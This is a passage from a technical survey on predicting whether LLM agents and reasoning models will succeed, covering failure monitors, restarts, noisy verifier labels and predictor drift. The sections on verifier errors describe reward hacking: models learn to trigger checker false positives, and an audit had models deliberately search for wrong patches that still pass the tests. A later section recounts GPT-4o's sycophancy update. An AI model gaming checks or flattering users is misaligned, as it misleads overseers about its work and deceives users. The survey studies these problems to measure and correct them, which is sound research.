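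Comparing runs at the same task doesn't remove every confounder when the runs come from several models, because a predictor can identify the stronger model. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, measured this with 3,492 runs in which seven models each attempted the issues in SWE-bench Verified once. They estimated each issue's difficulty from the share of 16 other models that had failed it. That estimate alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that used the runs reached about 0.62.

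Within an issue, the predictors that read the run had an AUROC of about 0.60. Predicting from only the model's identity and overall failure rate gave 0.72. The run-reading predictors did worst, at about 0.42, on pairs in which the generally weaker model had succeeded and the stronger one had failed. This below-chance score suggests that they were picking up which model made the run more than the state of the run. Adding their scores to issue difficulty and model identity did not measurably change the pooled AUROC in any of 18 versions.

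### The same pattern in mathematical reasoning

Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. He predicted whether each answer was correct from the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. Published probes that read a model's activations during reasoning have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

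He then reconstructed one of those probes, which predicts the outcome after just four tokens of reasoning. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84, but its AUROC among answers to the same problem was 0.496, measured on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. The pooled figure fell to about 0.55 by the 32nd token, which suggests that the probe relied on information about the question that faded as the model wrote.

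A probe can also use the model's next-token probabilities. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, averaged over the response. They compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect response across five models and three benchmarks. The correct response had the larger gap in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. About 99% of the pairs were from different questions, so the pooled AUROC, 0.799, was close to the different-question figure.

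Some of that advantage comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly. When Zhou and colleagues left these out, their score for ranking questions by pass rate fell from 0.740 to 0.666, which was no longer clearly above the AUROC of 0.615 for ranking responses to the same question.

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, report a stronger within-problem signal. They divided 44,662 reasoning traces into moves such as backtracking, hypothesizing and concluding. They predicted correctness from the order and frequency of these moves with a within-problem AUROC of 0.701, or 0.664 from the first half of a trace. But the traces came from 12 models, and they could also identify which model wrote a trace from its moves and characteristic phrases, with an AUROC of 0.987. Part of the within-problem signal could therefore come from differences in ability between the models, as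 in the coding runs that Shi and Assunção studied.

### Later signals and weaker agents

Successful and failed runs at the same task do eventually become easier to tell apart. In Srinivasan and colleagues' largest collection, within-task AUROC rose from chance at 20,000 tokens to 0.52 at 30,000, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. By 60,000 tokens only 23% of the runs were still going, so stopping failing runs at that point would save less compute. Even the overlap between the finished edits and the reference solution had a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

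Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed group of Llama runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the gradual rise isn't just a result of shorter runs dropping out. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed near 0.50 through 20 turns.

Weaker agents seem to fail in more recognisable ways. Among the 17 models in one collection, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. After ten turns of the Llama runs, it was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The models differ in more than strength, but if the pattern holds, failing attempts will become harder for monitors to detect as agents improve.

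In mathematics, the within-problem signal can be concentrated in a few problems. Bulut trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average activations, so that the probe couldn't use difficulty. Its AUROC reached 0.556 at 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems, all with few failures. In two of them, the wrong answers were several times shorter than the right ones because the model answered with hardly any reasoning.

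Training a predictor on pairs of runs at the same task keeps it from relying on task difficulty, but the measured gains have been small. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor to rank such pairs, and its within-task AUROC was 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Srinivasan and colleagues found no gain from paired training at 20,000 tokens, but they left out the test-progress labels that Wang and colleagues used in FailFast. FailFast may detect more because it has those labels and waits until step 20, but its main results are pooled over tasks, so they may partly reflect task difficulty.

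A poorly chosen checkpoint can also make early prediction look easier than it is. Predicting a quarter of the way through a run requires knowing how long the run will be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one published monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 at the quarter mark, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much of the run. Using the final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

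### Restart or continue

A fresh attempt could fix many failures if developers knew which runs to abandon. Shi and Assunção studied a set of repeated runs by two older Llama models and attributed 53% of the variation in outcomes to issue difficulty and 42% to differences between runs by the same model on the same issue. A monitor that mostly detects difficulty will flag the wrong runs, because a second attempt at a very hard issue will probably fail too.

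Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts by replaying stored runs. They stopped the lowest-scoring runs at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded run of the same task, with the two runs sharing one token budget. For comparison, they stopped the same share of runs at random. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, stopping runs by score raised the share of tasks solved by up to 1.98 percentage points over random stopping.

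Most of the 1.98 points came from the monitor stopping fewer runs on easy tasks, where an interrupted run would probably have succeeded, so the result is compatible with a within-task AUROC of 0.50. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute 1.75 points to choosing which tasks to interrupt and 0.24 to choosing among runs on the same task.

Letting every run continue was better than either kind of restart. For an agent based on Qwen3.5, continuing solved 28.7% of the tasks within the budget, using an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7%, using 69,900 tokens. After a restart, the agent had to explore the software again with only 55,000 tokens left.

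Continuing was better in 216 of 224 combinations of budget, threshold, agent and stopping rule, and tied in seven. This total is less impressive because half of the combinations had budgets so small that few new runs could have finished. With the two larger budgets, continuing was still better in 111 of 112 combinations.

Bulut found the same for mathematical reasoning with Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model. Continuing a long partial solution beat starting again in all nine comparisons with equal total tokens. In most cases, a fresh attempt with a larger budget could reach a similar success rate, so the partial solution mainly saved computation.

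Restarts work better if the new run can use the old one's edits. After an alarm from FailFast, Wang and colleagues started a new run without the earlier conversation, but the agent could inspect, apply or ignore the saved edits. With a threshold meant to stop 25% of successful runs, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's solve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms reached 66.8%.

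Their figures attribute the difference to the runs that the alarms stop. Out of 1,000 runs, these include about 228 that would have failed and 160 that would have succeeded.

| After the alarm | Failures turned into successes | Successes lost | Net change per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from scratch | 46 | 44 | +2 |
| Restart with saved edits | 66 | 14 | +52 |

Keeping the edits helped more by limiting the damage from false alarms than by rescuing failing runs. It also raised total token use by 43.8%, compared with 18.2% for restarting from scratch, partly because the old run continues until its edits stop changing. The alarms were the same in both conditions, so the comparison measures the value of keeping the edits. To measure the value of the alarms, Wang and colleagues would also have needed to restart randomly chosen runs with those runs' edits kept.

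### Using difficulty to allocate computation

Forecasts of difficulty are still useful for deciding which tasks to attempt and how much compute to use on each. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed an agent's runs on 500 issues with a total limit of 2 million tokens. Attempting the issues in rotation solved 53. Choosing them by the ratio of another model's success rate to the average number of tokens per run solved about 167. The token averages came from the complete record, though, so part of that improvement would not carry over to new tasks.

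Stopping runs early showed no benefit over choosing tasks alone. On 250 issues with a second model, adding a monitor to the choice of tasks solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer issues on average than choosing tasks alone, though this difference could be due to chance. Stopping runs without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer. Using simulated monitors, the researchers estimated that stopping would help only if within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors had scored 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. StopLoss reported savings with much weaker predictions, but Liang and colleagues compared stopping with running every task to the end, not with choosing tasks in advance.

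Zhou and colleagues used the early and late parts of a response for different decisions. They kept sampling responses to a question until 32 had high enough certainty in their first 1,000 tokens, or until they had 256 responses in total. Easy questions therefore needed fewer samples. They then weighted each response's vote by its certainty over the last 500 tokens, where the signal about correctness was stronger. Compared with a majority vote over 256 responses, this cut token use by 82.4% and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. All of the saving came from the early signal, which on its own lowered accuracy slightly, to 78.44%.

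### What replay leaves out

Replay works well for decisions that don't change what the agent does. If a monitor stops a run at step 30, the record shows what resources the first 30 steps used and whether the run would have succeeded. Another recorded run at the same task can also reasonably stand in for a restart from scratch.

Recorded runs can't show what happens when an agent receives a warning, advice or half-finished edits, because none of them continued from that point. The restarts with saved edits therefore required new runs. Recorded runs can also go out of date, since a monitor trained on one version of an agent may fail after developers retrain the agent.

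Intervening during a run can lower an agent's success rate even when the monitor predicts failures accurately. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a trade-off between recovering runs that would have failed and disrupting runs that would have succeeded. Suppose an intervention recovers 20% of failures and disrupts 10% of successes. An agent that normally succeeds in half its runs gains 10 percentage points and loses 5, while one that succeeds in 80% gains 4 and loses 8.

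*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes a monitor that had an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded runs. When it intervened in live runs, success rates fell by 0 to 26 points, depending on the agent. Wang and colleagues also found that the effect varied by agent with an earlier method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives an agent written advice during the run. The advice raised Qwen3.5-9B's solve rate by 4.2 points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. A developer can estimate an intervention's effect with a small live trial before using it on every run.

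## Audits of outcome labels: answers marked wrongly

A checker can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors in reinforcement learning, where the checker's verdict is the reward. Gupta and Joshi found that which error a checker tends to make depends mostly on what it tests and who built it. Success predictors are trained on the same kinds of verdicts, so these error rates matter for them too.

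### Where wrong labels come from

Some answer keys are wrong or incomplete. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that 16.4% of the mathematics answers they re-examined, all of which earlier researchers had marked wrong, were right. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one. In others the answer matched the key but was written in a different form, which the matching program failed to recognize. Zhu and Kang also checked 600 examples from BIRD, which pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%).

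Matching rules mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 mathematics responses that a common rule-based checker had rejected, and had two language models judge them again. Both models accepted 87,000 of them (38.5%). The researchers read 200 of these and found one that was wrong. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

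The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, not of the right ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of right answers on average, and that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. The 14% and the 38.5% are compatible. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, a checker that rejects 14% of right answers and all wrong ones will reject 312 answers, and 112 of those (36%) will be right.

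Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match. How often a checker rejects correct answers also depends on its settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewordings of reference answers.

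Test suites usually err by accepting wrong programs, because a program passes if no test covers its mistake. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many automatically generated tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, and found wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lowered models' scores by as much as 28.9%.

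*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the source of many outcome labels for coding agents, have this kind of gap. Claude Sonnet 4 deliberately searched for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution, and found one for 22.4% of 49 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Ordinary wrong patches pass the tests less often than these deliberate searches suggest. On the public leaderboard of another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, the audit found that 12 of the 1,344 passes it checked were wrong.

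Judging models tend to accept too many answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one judging model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One exception, the mathematics scoring model AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Judging models also check the rewritten goals in hindsight relabelling, so their errors can enter those records too.

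### What a predictor learns from faulty labels

Let *p* be the true success rate among answers that give the predictor the same input. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* and rejects a right one with probability *b*, whatever the question or the answer looks like. Right answers that pass make up *p*(1 − *b*) of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − *p*)*a*. The share labelled "right" is therefore

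*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

A predictor trained with a proper scoring rule learns this share instead of *p*. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10, it learns 0.15 + 0.75*p*.

| True success rate | Rate the predictor learns | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.225 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | +0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | −0.075 |

The predictor overestimates the chance of success on hard questions and underestimates it on easy ones. The two effects cancel when the true chance of success is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.6 here.

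Testing on more answers marked by the same checker doesn't reveal the problem. If the three groups are equally large, the predictor's ECE is zero on the checker's labels but 0.075 on the true outcomes. A predictor that gave the true rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would have an ECE of 0.075 on the checker's labels, so a developer comparing the two on those labels would choose the worse one. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive the same relation and point out that a larger test set generally doesn't reduce the bias.

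Wrong labels harm ranking less. As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, answers with a higher true success rate still get a higher prediction. But the measured AUROC moves toward 0.5, because some answers marked as successes are failures and vice versa. If half of the answers are right, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of about 0.73 at these error rates.

Applying the formula to rates in Gupta and Joshi's review shows how much the choice of checker could matter. The last two columns assume errors are random.

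| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Learned when the true rate is 0.1 | Learned when the true rate is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Judging model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.08 | 0.55 |

The same distortion affects confidence trained by reinforcement learning. In the combined reward, *z* is the checker's verdict, so the confidence that maximizes reward is the checker's acceptance rate. Accuracy is less sensitive, because subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant *a*, and the factor 1 − *a* − *b* only shrinks the differences between responses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct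 rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%. With 40% reversed, a success predictor that couldn't tell which questions had reversed labels would learn 0.42 for a true rate of 0.1 and 0.58 for a true rate of 0.9, so its probabilities would be nearly useless.

Measurements on a trained classifier show the same shift toward lower confidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared classifiers trained on clean labels with others trained after some labels were randomly changed. With clean labels, average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above accuracy. With 10% of the labels changed it was 4.6 points below accuracy, and with 40% changed it was 24.3 points below. ECE was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with 10% changed, a small difference because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Each noise level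 had only one training run. Part of the shift may come from the final adjustment of the probabilities, which used held-out examples with the same wrong labels.

Labelling errors can make a system abstain too often. *IntroConformal* (2026) tests a method that filters out doubtful statements about images, using a threshold set on labelled examples. It reports that reversing 15% of those labels at random raised the abstention rate from 25.0% to 77.1%. The risk from false statements fell from 0.054 to below 0.001, far under the permitted 0.10, so the system was discarding answers it could safely have given. Errors that consistently favour acceptance could instead make the threshold too lax.

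### Random and systematic errors

The formula assumes that errors are random, meaning that every right answer has the same chance of being rejected and every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question and the answer. A predictor can learn to forecast systematic errors, which will improve its scores on the checker's labels.

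Suppose short and long answers are equally common and both are right 70% of the time. The checker accepts every right short answer, rejects 40% of the right long ones, and rejects every wrong answer. The labels give short answers a success rate of 0.70 and long ones 0.42. A predictor that uses only length will be perfectly calibrated on those labels and have an AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC on the true outcomes is 0.50.

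Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this problem in common comparisons of confidence methods. They tested eight methods on four models and four question-answering datasets, and graded the answers in seven ways. Some graders measured word overlap with a reference answer, which favours short answers. Some confidence methods also favour short answers, because they multiply the probabilities of all the tokens and each extra token shrinks the product. This shared bias made those methods look better than they were. Answer length alone did well as a confidence score under several of these graders, but it ranked last when language models graded the answers.

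Santilli and colleagues proved that labelling errors systematically favour some methods if the errors are related to the confidence scores, but not otherwise. They also had four people grade each of 450 answers. Language models used as judges agreed with these annotators best, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using them after checking them against human labels, even though they make errors elsewhere.

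A judging model can share other biases with a predictor, especially if both are language models from the same family. Both may treat the same plausible but false answer as correct, which would raise the predictor's measured AUROC. Xiao and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their judging model the correct answers. The overlap in biases is greatest when a model labels its own answers.

Incomplete test suites produce persistent errors, because a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested how this affects training. Zhang used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a programming benchmark. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five otherwise identical runs used about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

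Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each task. On 77 tasks, at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs for those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% for the other 173 tasks.

Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The share was 68.8% in an earlier version of the audit, before Zhang excluded more cases in which the tests were at fault.

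The incomplete tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points but did little measurable harm. On tasks held out of training, the model's solve rate was only 0.2 points lower than that of the model trained with the extra tests. The wrong programs were mostly of kinds the untrained model already wrote, and their share of the rewards didn't grow over 400 training steps. Results were similar for two other small models but might differ for larger models or longer training.

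A success predictor trained on the same records would be affected more. Suppose programs for the 77 leaky tasks pass the original tests 80% of the time. If 45.9% of those passes fail the extra tests and about half of these failures are real, the true success rate is about 63%. The predictor would learn to predict 80%, and more attempts at each task wouldn't correct it. Adjusting for the average error rate wouldn't help much either, because that rate would be too high for most tasks and too low for the leaky ones.

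Models can also learn to trigger a checker's errors during reinforcement learning. In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives could stop a model from improving early in training or make its accuracy collapse, even when they were rare at the start. Random errors and most systematic false negatives only delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeat it. Once a model has learned to trigger these errors, its records will contain many wrong answers marked correct, so an error rate measured before training will be too low.

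### Approval in place of correctness

When no answer key or test exists, developers may use people's reactions as outcome labels. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, but users can like wrong answers. Suppose users approve 90% of right answers, 60% of wrong answers that agree with them, and 20% of wrong answers that contradict them. If two answers each have a 30% chance of being right, a predictor trained on these ratings will give 0.69 to the one that agrees with the user and 0.41 to the one that contradicts them.

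OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, "noticeably more sycophantic". The model had learned to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

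OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before release, partly because the tests relied on similar evidence. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and their usage. Relying on these measures resembles checking a predictor's calibration on the labels that trained it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later said the release was the wrong decision.

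### Stronger checkers and panels of judges

A rule-based checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, so one remedy is to have a language model review only the answers the checker rejects. Huang and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On one mathematics dataset, about 24 of every 100 rejected answers were right. The model recovered about 12 of these but also accepted about 4 wrong answers, so the number of wrong labels fell from about 24 to about 16. When they used both checkers to train Qwen2.5-7B, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

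Xu and colleagues also trained a small model to review rejections. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points from it, but note that nobody has published how often it accepts wrong answers. That rate matters because replacing false negatives with false positives can make a success predictor's predictions too high instead of too low.

A judging model's higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee better training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a judging model that was more accurate than the original on such a set, but the answering model learned to produce wrong answers that the judging model accepted. Adding tests can also introduce errors. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

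Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

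9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With this correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above about 2.6.

| Dataset | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy. When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. People often disagree on these tasks, and judges that compare a short answer with a key may do better.

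### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows *a* and *b*, and the errors are random, the formula can be reversed. When the checker's acceptance rate is *q*, the true success rate is

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With the earlier values, a prediction of 0.825 becomes 0.675/0.75 = 0.9. The division also magnifies chance errors in *q*, by a factor of 1.3 here and 5 if *a* and *b* were both 0.4.

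Hanada and Futami estimate the error rates from the pattern of agreement among several annotators, without any true labels. They tested the correction on predictors for four datasets in which simulated annotators made random errors. On the income dataset ACSIncome, the predictors' average ECE was 6.6%. Refitting the probabilities to the uncorrected labels raised it to 9.2%, while refitting them to corrected labels lowered it to 0.8%. One version of the correction made calibration worse on another dataset.

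They also used photographs from an earlier study in which people had made real labelling mistakes. Refitting to the average of three people's labels reduced the ECE measured on those labels from 2.8% to 0.5%, but made calibration worse against the reference labels. The corrected refit raised the ECE on people's labels to 4.3% but improved calibration against the reference labels. A developer without reference labels would have wrongly concluded that the first refit was the better one.

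The method assumes that annotators err independently given the true answer, which Kohli's judges clearly didn't. Judges that make the same mistakes will seem more accurate than they are, because the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. The estimated *a* and *b* will then tend to be too low, and the correction too weak.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction to rewards. If the error rates are known, it recovers the average update that correct labels would have produced, at least for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. But Zhu and Kang found that existing corrections failed when the errors depended on the question. When half of their mathematics problems had wrong reference answers, the best method did no better than ordinary GRPO, and its model was more than 3 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. Correcting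 the reference answers themselves worked better. On the database tasks, models trained on the 600 corrected examples did 5 to 12 percentage points better than models trained on the originals.

### Auditing a sample

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that one can't tell from a checker's verdicts alone which accepted answers are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong, so the training record is the same in both cases and no analysis of it can distinguish them. More verdicts from the same checker don't help, so outside information about correctness is necessary.

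Moya and colleagues tested audits with a small language model on a digit-replacement task, using a checker that checked only part of each answer. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. When audits provided the true label of every accepted answer during training, 97.2% were right at the end. When audits covered a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were right. The researchers had made the checker's error easy for the model to find, and their audits were always correct. Human auditors would make some mistakes, and a rarer or more varied error would need a larger sample.

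Auditors can estimate the error rates needed for the correction to a success predictor, but they have to check rejected answers as well as accepted ones. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers, and auditors find that 10% of the accepted answers are wrong and 15% of the rejected ones are right. Out of 100 answers, 54 are right and accepted, 6 are wrong and accepted, 6 are right and rejected, and 34 are wrong and rejected. So *a*, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, is 6/40, or 0.15, and *b*, the share of right answers that are rejected, is 6/60, or 0.10. If the auditors check 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers, the standard errors are about 0.03 for *a* and 0.02 for *b*.

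A random sample gives only average rates, so it works poorly when a few tasks have most of the errors. Zhang's inexpensive check before training can help find those tasks, because it predicted which ones would later reward programs that failed the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false positives. Auditors could also sample separately by answer length and format to expose the kind of bias that Santilli and colleagues found. The estimates hold only for the model that wrote the audited answers, because a new version may write answers that the checker misjudges more often.

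## Repeated training: how predictions change the record they are trained on

When the answering model changes, an audit's error rates go out of date, and a success predictor can too. Developers who repeatedly retrain a system on its own results face four problems. Old results may not describe the current model. The system may stop collecting outcomes for questions the predictor rates as hopeless. A model that grades its own answers may learn to repeat its mistakes. A model that trains on its own ungraded answers may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

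### Predictors that go out of date

Suppose a model gets 40% of a class of questions right when a developer records its answers, and 60% right after more training. A predictor trained on the old record will still predict 40%. A modest number of new outcomes would correct this, because only the predicted success rate is wrong. The errors can be worse when a predictor relies on the model's reasoning or activations, because training can change how those relate to success.

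*Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of six existing methods on a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool. The researchers set up each method on the model before this training and applied it unchanged to the model after it. The table shows how well the methods ranked answers to real search queries.

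| Method | What it uses | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Response of the activations to small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Structure of the agent's run | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the model's pretrained version | 0.659 | 0.656 |
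| P(Sufficient) | Whether the model has gathered enough information | 0.627 | 0.689 |

After training, CCPS's AUROC fell by 34%, and it ranked answers no better than guessing. The two versions of MICE lost about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. The weakest method before training was the best afterwards, so a developer who compared the methods on the original model would have chosen the wrong one.

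To find the cause, Ren and colleagues kept only questions for which the original and trained models had the same search results and gave the same answer. CCPS and MICE still did worse on the trained model. Replacing the trained model's reasoning with the original's recovered 45% and 52% of the remaining loss for the two versions of MICE, but only 11% for CCPS. CCPS reads the activations directly, and these may have changed even where the text was the same.

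Refitting a predictor may not restore all of its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probes during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, though these probes decoded information about the current context rather than the chance of success. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted once at the start, and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at every checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the drop.

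Ordinary pretraining seems to do less harm. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe fitted at an early checkpoint of OLMo3-7B had an AUROC of 0.764 there and 0.763 at a much later one. Adding random noise to the later checkpoint's weights lowered the model's benchmark score from 0.498 to 0.292, but the score predicted from the probe fell only from 0.516 to 0.456. AUROC stayed above 0.75 throughout, so a predictor can continue to rank answers well while its probabilities become far too high.

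Ren and colleagues propose a way to update a predictor without new outcome labels. They stop each run just before its final answer and sample five short answers from that point. Runs in which the five answers agree are more likely to be right, both before and after reinforcement learning. The method therefore works as follows:

1. Train a predictor on the original model's labelled runs, with the agreement among sampled answers as part of its input.
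2. Collect unlabelled runs from the new model, and rank them by this agreement and by how closely the sampled answers match the original model's.
3. Fit a small correction that moves the predictor's scores toward that ranking, with a penalty for moving them far.

The full method had an average AUROC of 0.721 on four question-answering datasets. Without the last two steps it was 0.704, well above DACA's 0.647, so most of the advantage came from the initial predictor. The correction needs a reasonable number of runs. It lowered the average to 0.631 with only two questions to learn from, and raised it to 0.716 with 64. Like the entropy-derived targets of Jenane and colleagues, it can't detect an error that the model makes consistently.

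### Questions that drop out of the record

Outcomes can correct a prediction only if the system keeps recording them. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of a class of questions, but the predictor gives them a 20% chance, and the system declines anything below 30%. The model never answers these questions, so the next training record has no outcomes for them and retraining leaves the prediction at 20%.

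Now suppose the predictor overestimates instead, giving a 40% chance to questions with a true success rate of 20%. The system answers them, about 20 of the first 100 answers are right, and retraining lowers the prediction to about 20%. Retraining therefore corrects overestimates but leaves the underestimates in place. The problem doesn't show up in the recorded answers, because the predictor can be perfectly calibrated on all the questions the system answers.

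Bad luck alone can make a system stop answering a class of questions. If a predictor estimates the success rate from ten attempts, a class with a true rate of 40% has a 17% chance of two or fewer successes. After such a result, the system would decline the whole class from then on.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Bail decisions are a standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them.

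Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, which Perdomo and colleagues called performative prediction in 2020. Suppose a system gives fewer tokens to questions with low predictions, and the model succeeds on 40% of a class of questions with the full budget but only 20% with the smaller one. If the system predicts 20%, the questions get the smaller budget and the new outcomes match the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable predictor, which is the best one for the data that its own use produces, from the predictor that does best when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

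One remedy is to attempt a random share of the declined questions. Attempting 5% of 1,000 declined questions gives 50 outcomes, about 20 of them successes. The estimate of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to show that 20% was too low. If low predictions reduce the token budget, these attempts need the full budget.

Each of the 50 outcomes represents 20 declined questions, so it should have 20 times the usual weight. Suppose the system also answered 1,000 easier questions and got 80% right. The success rate calculated from the record over all questions would be 78% without the weights and 60%, the true rate, with them.

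If a program marks the answers, the system can make the extra attempts this remedy requires without showing them to anyone. But if the outcome label is a user's reaction, a user has to see the doubtful answers.

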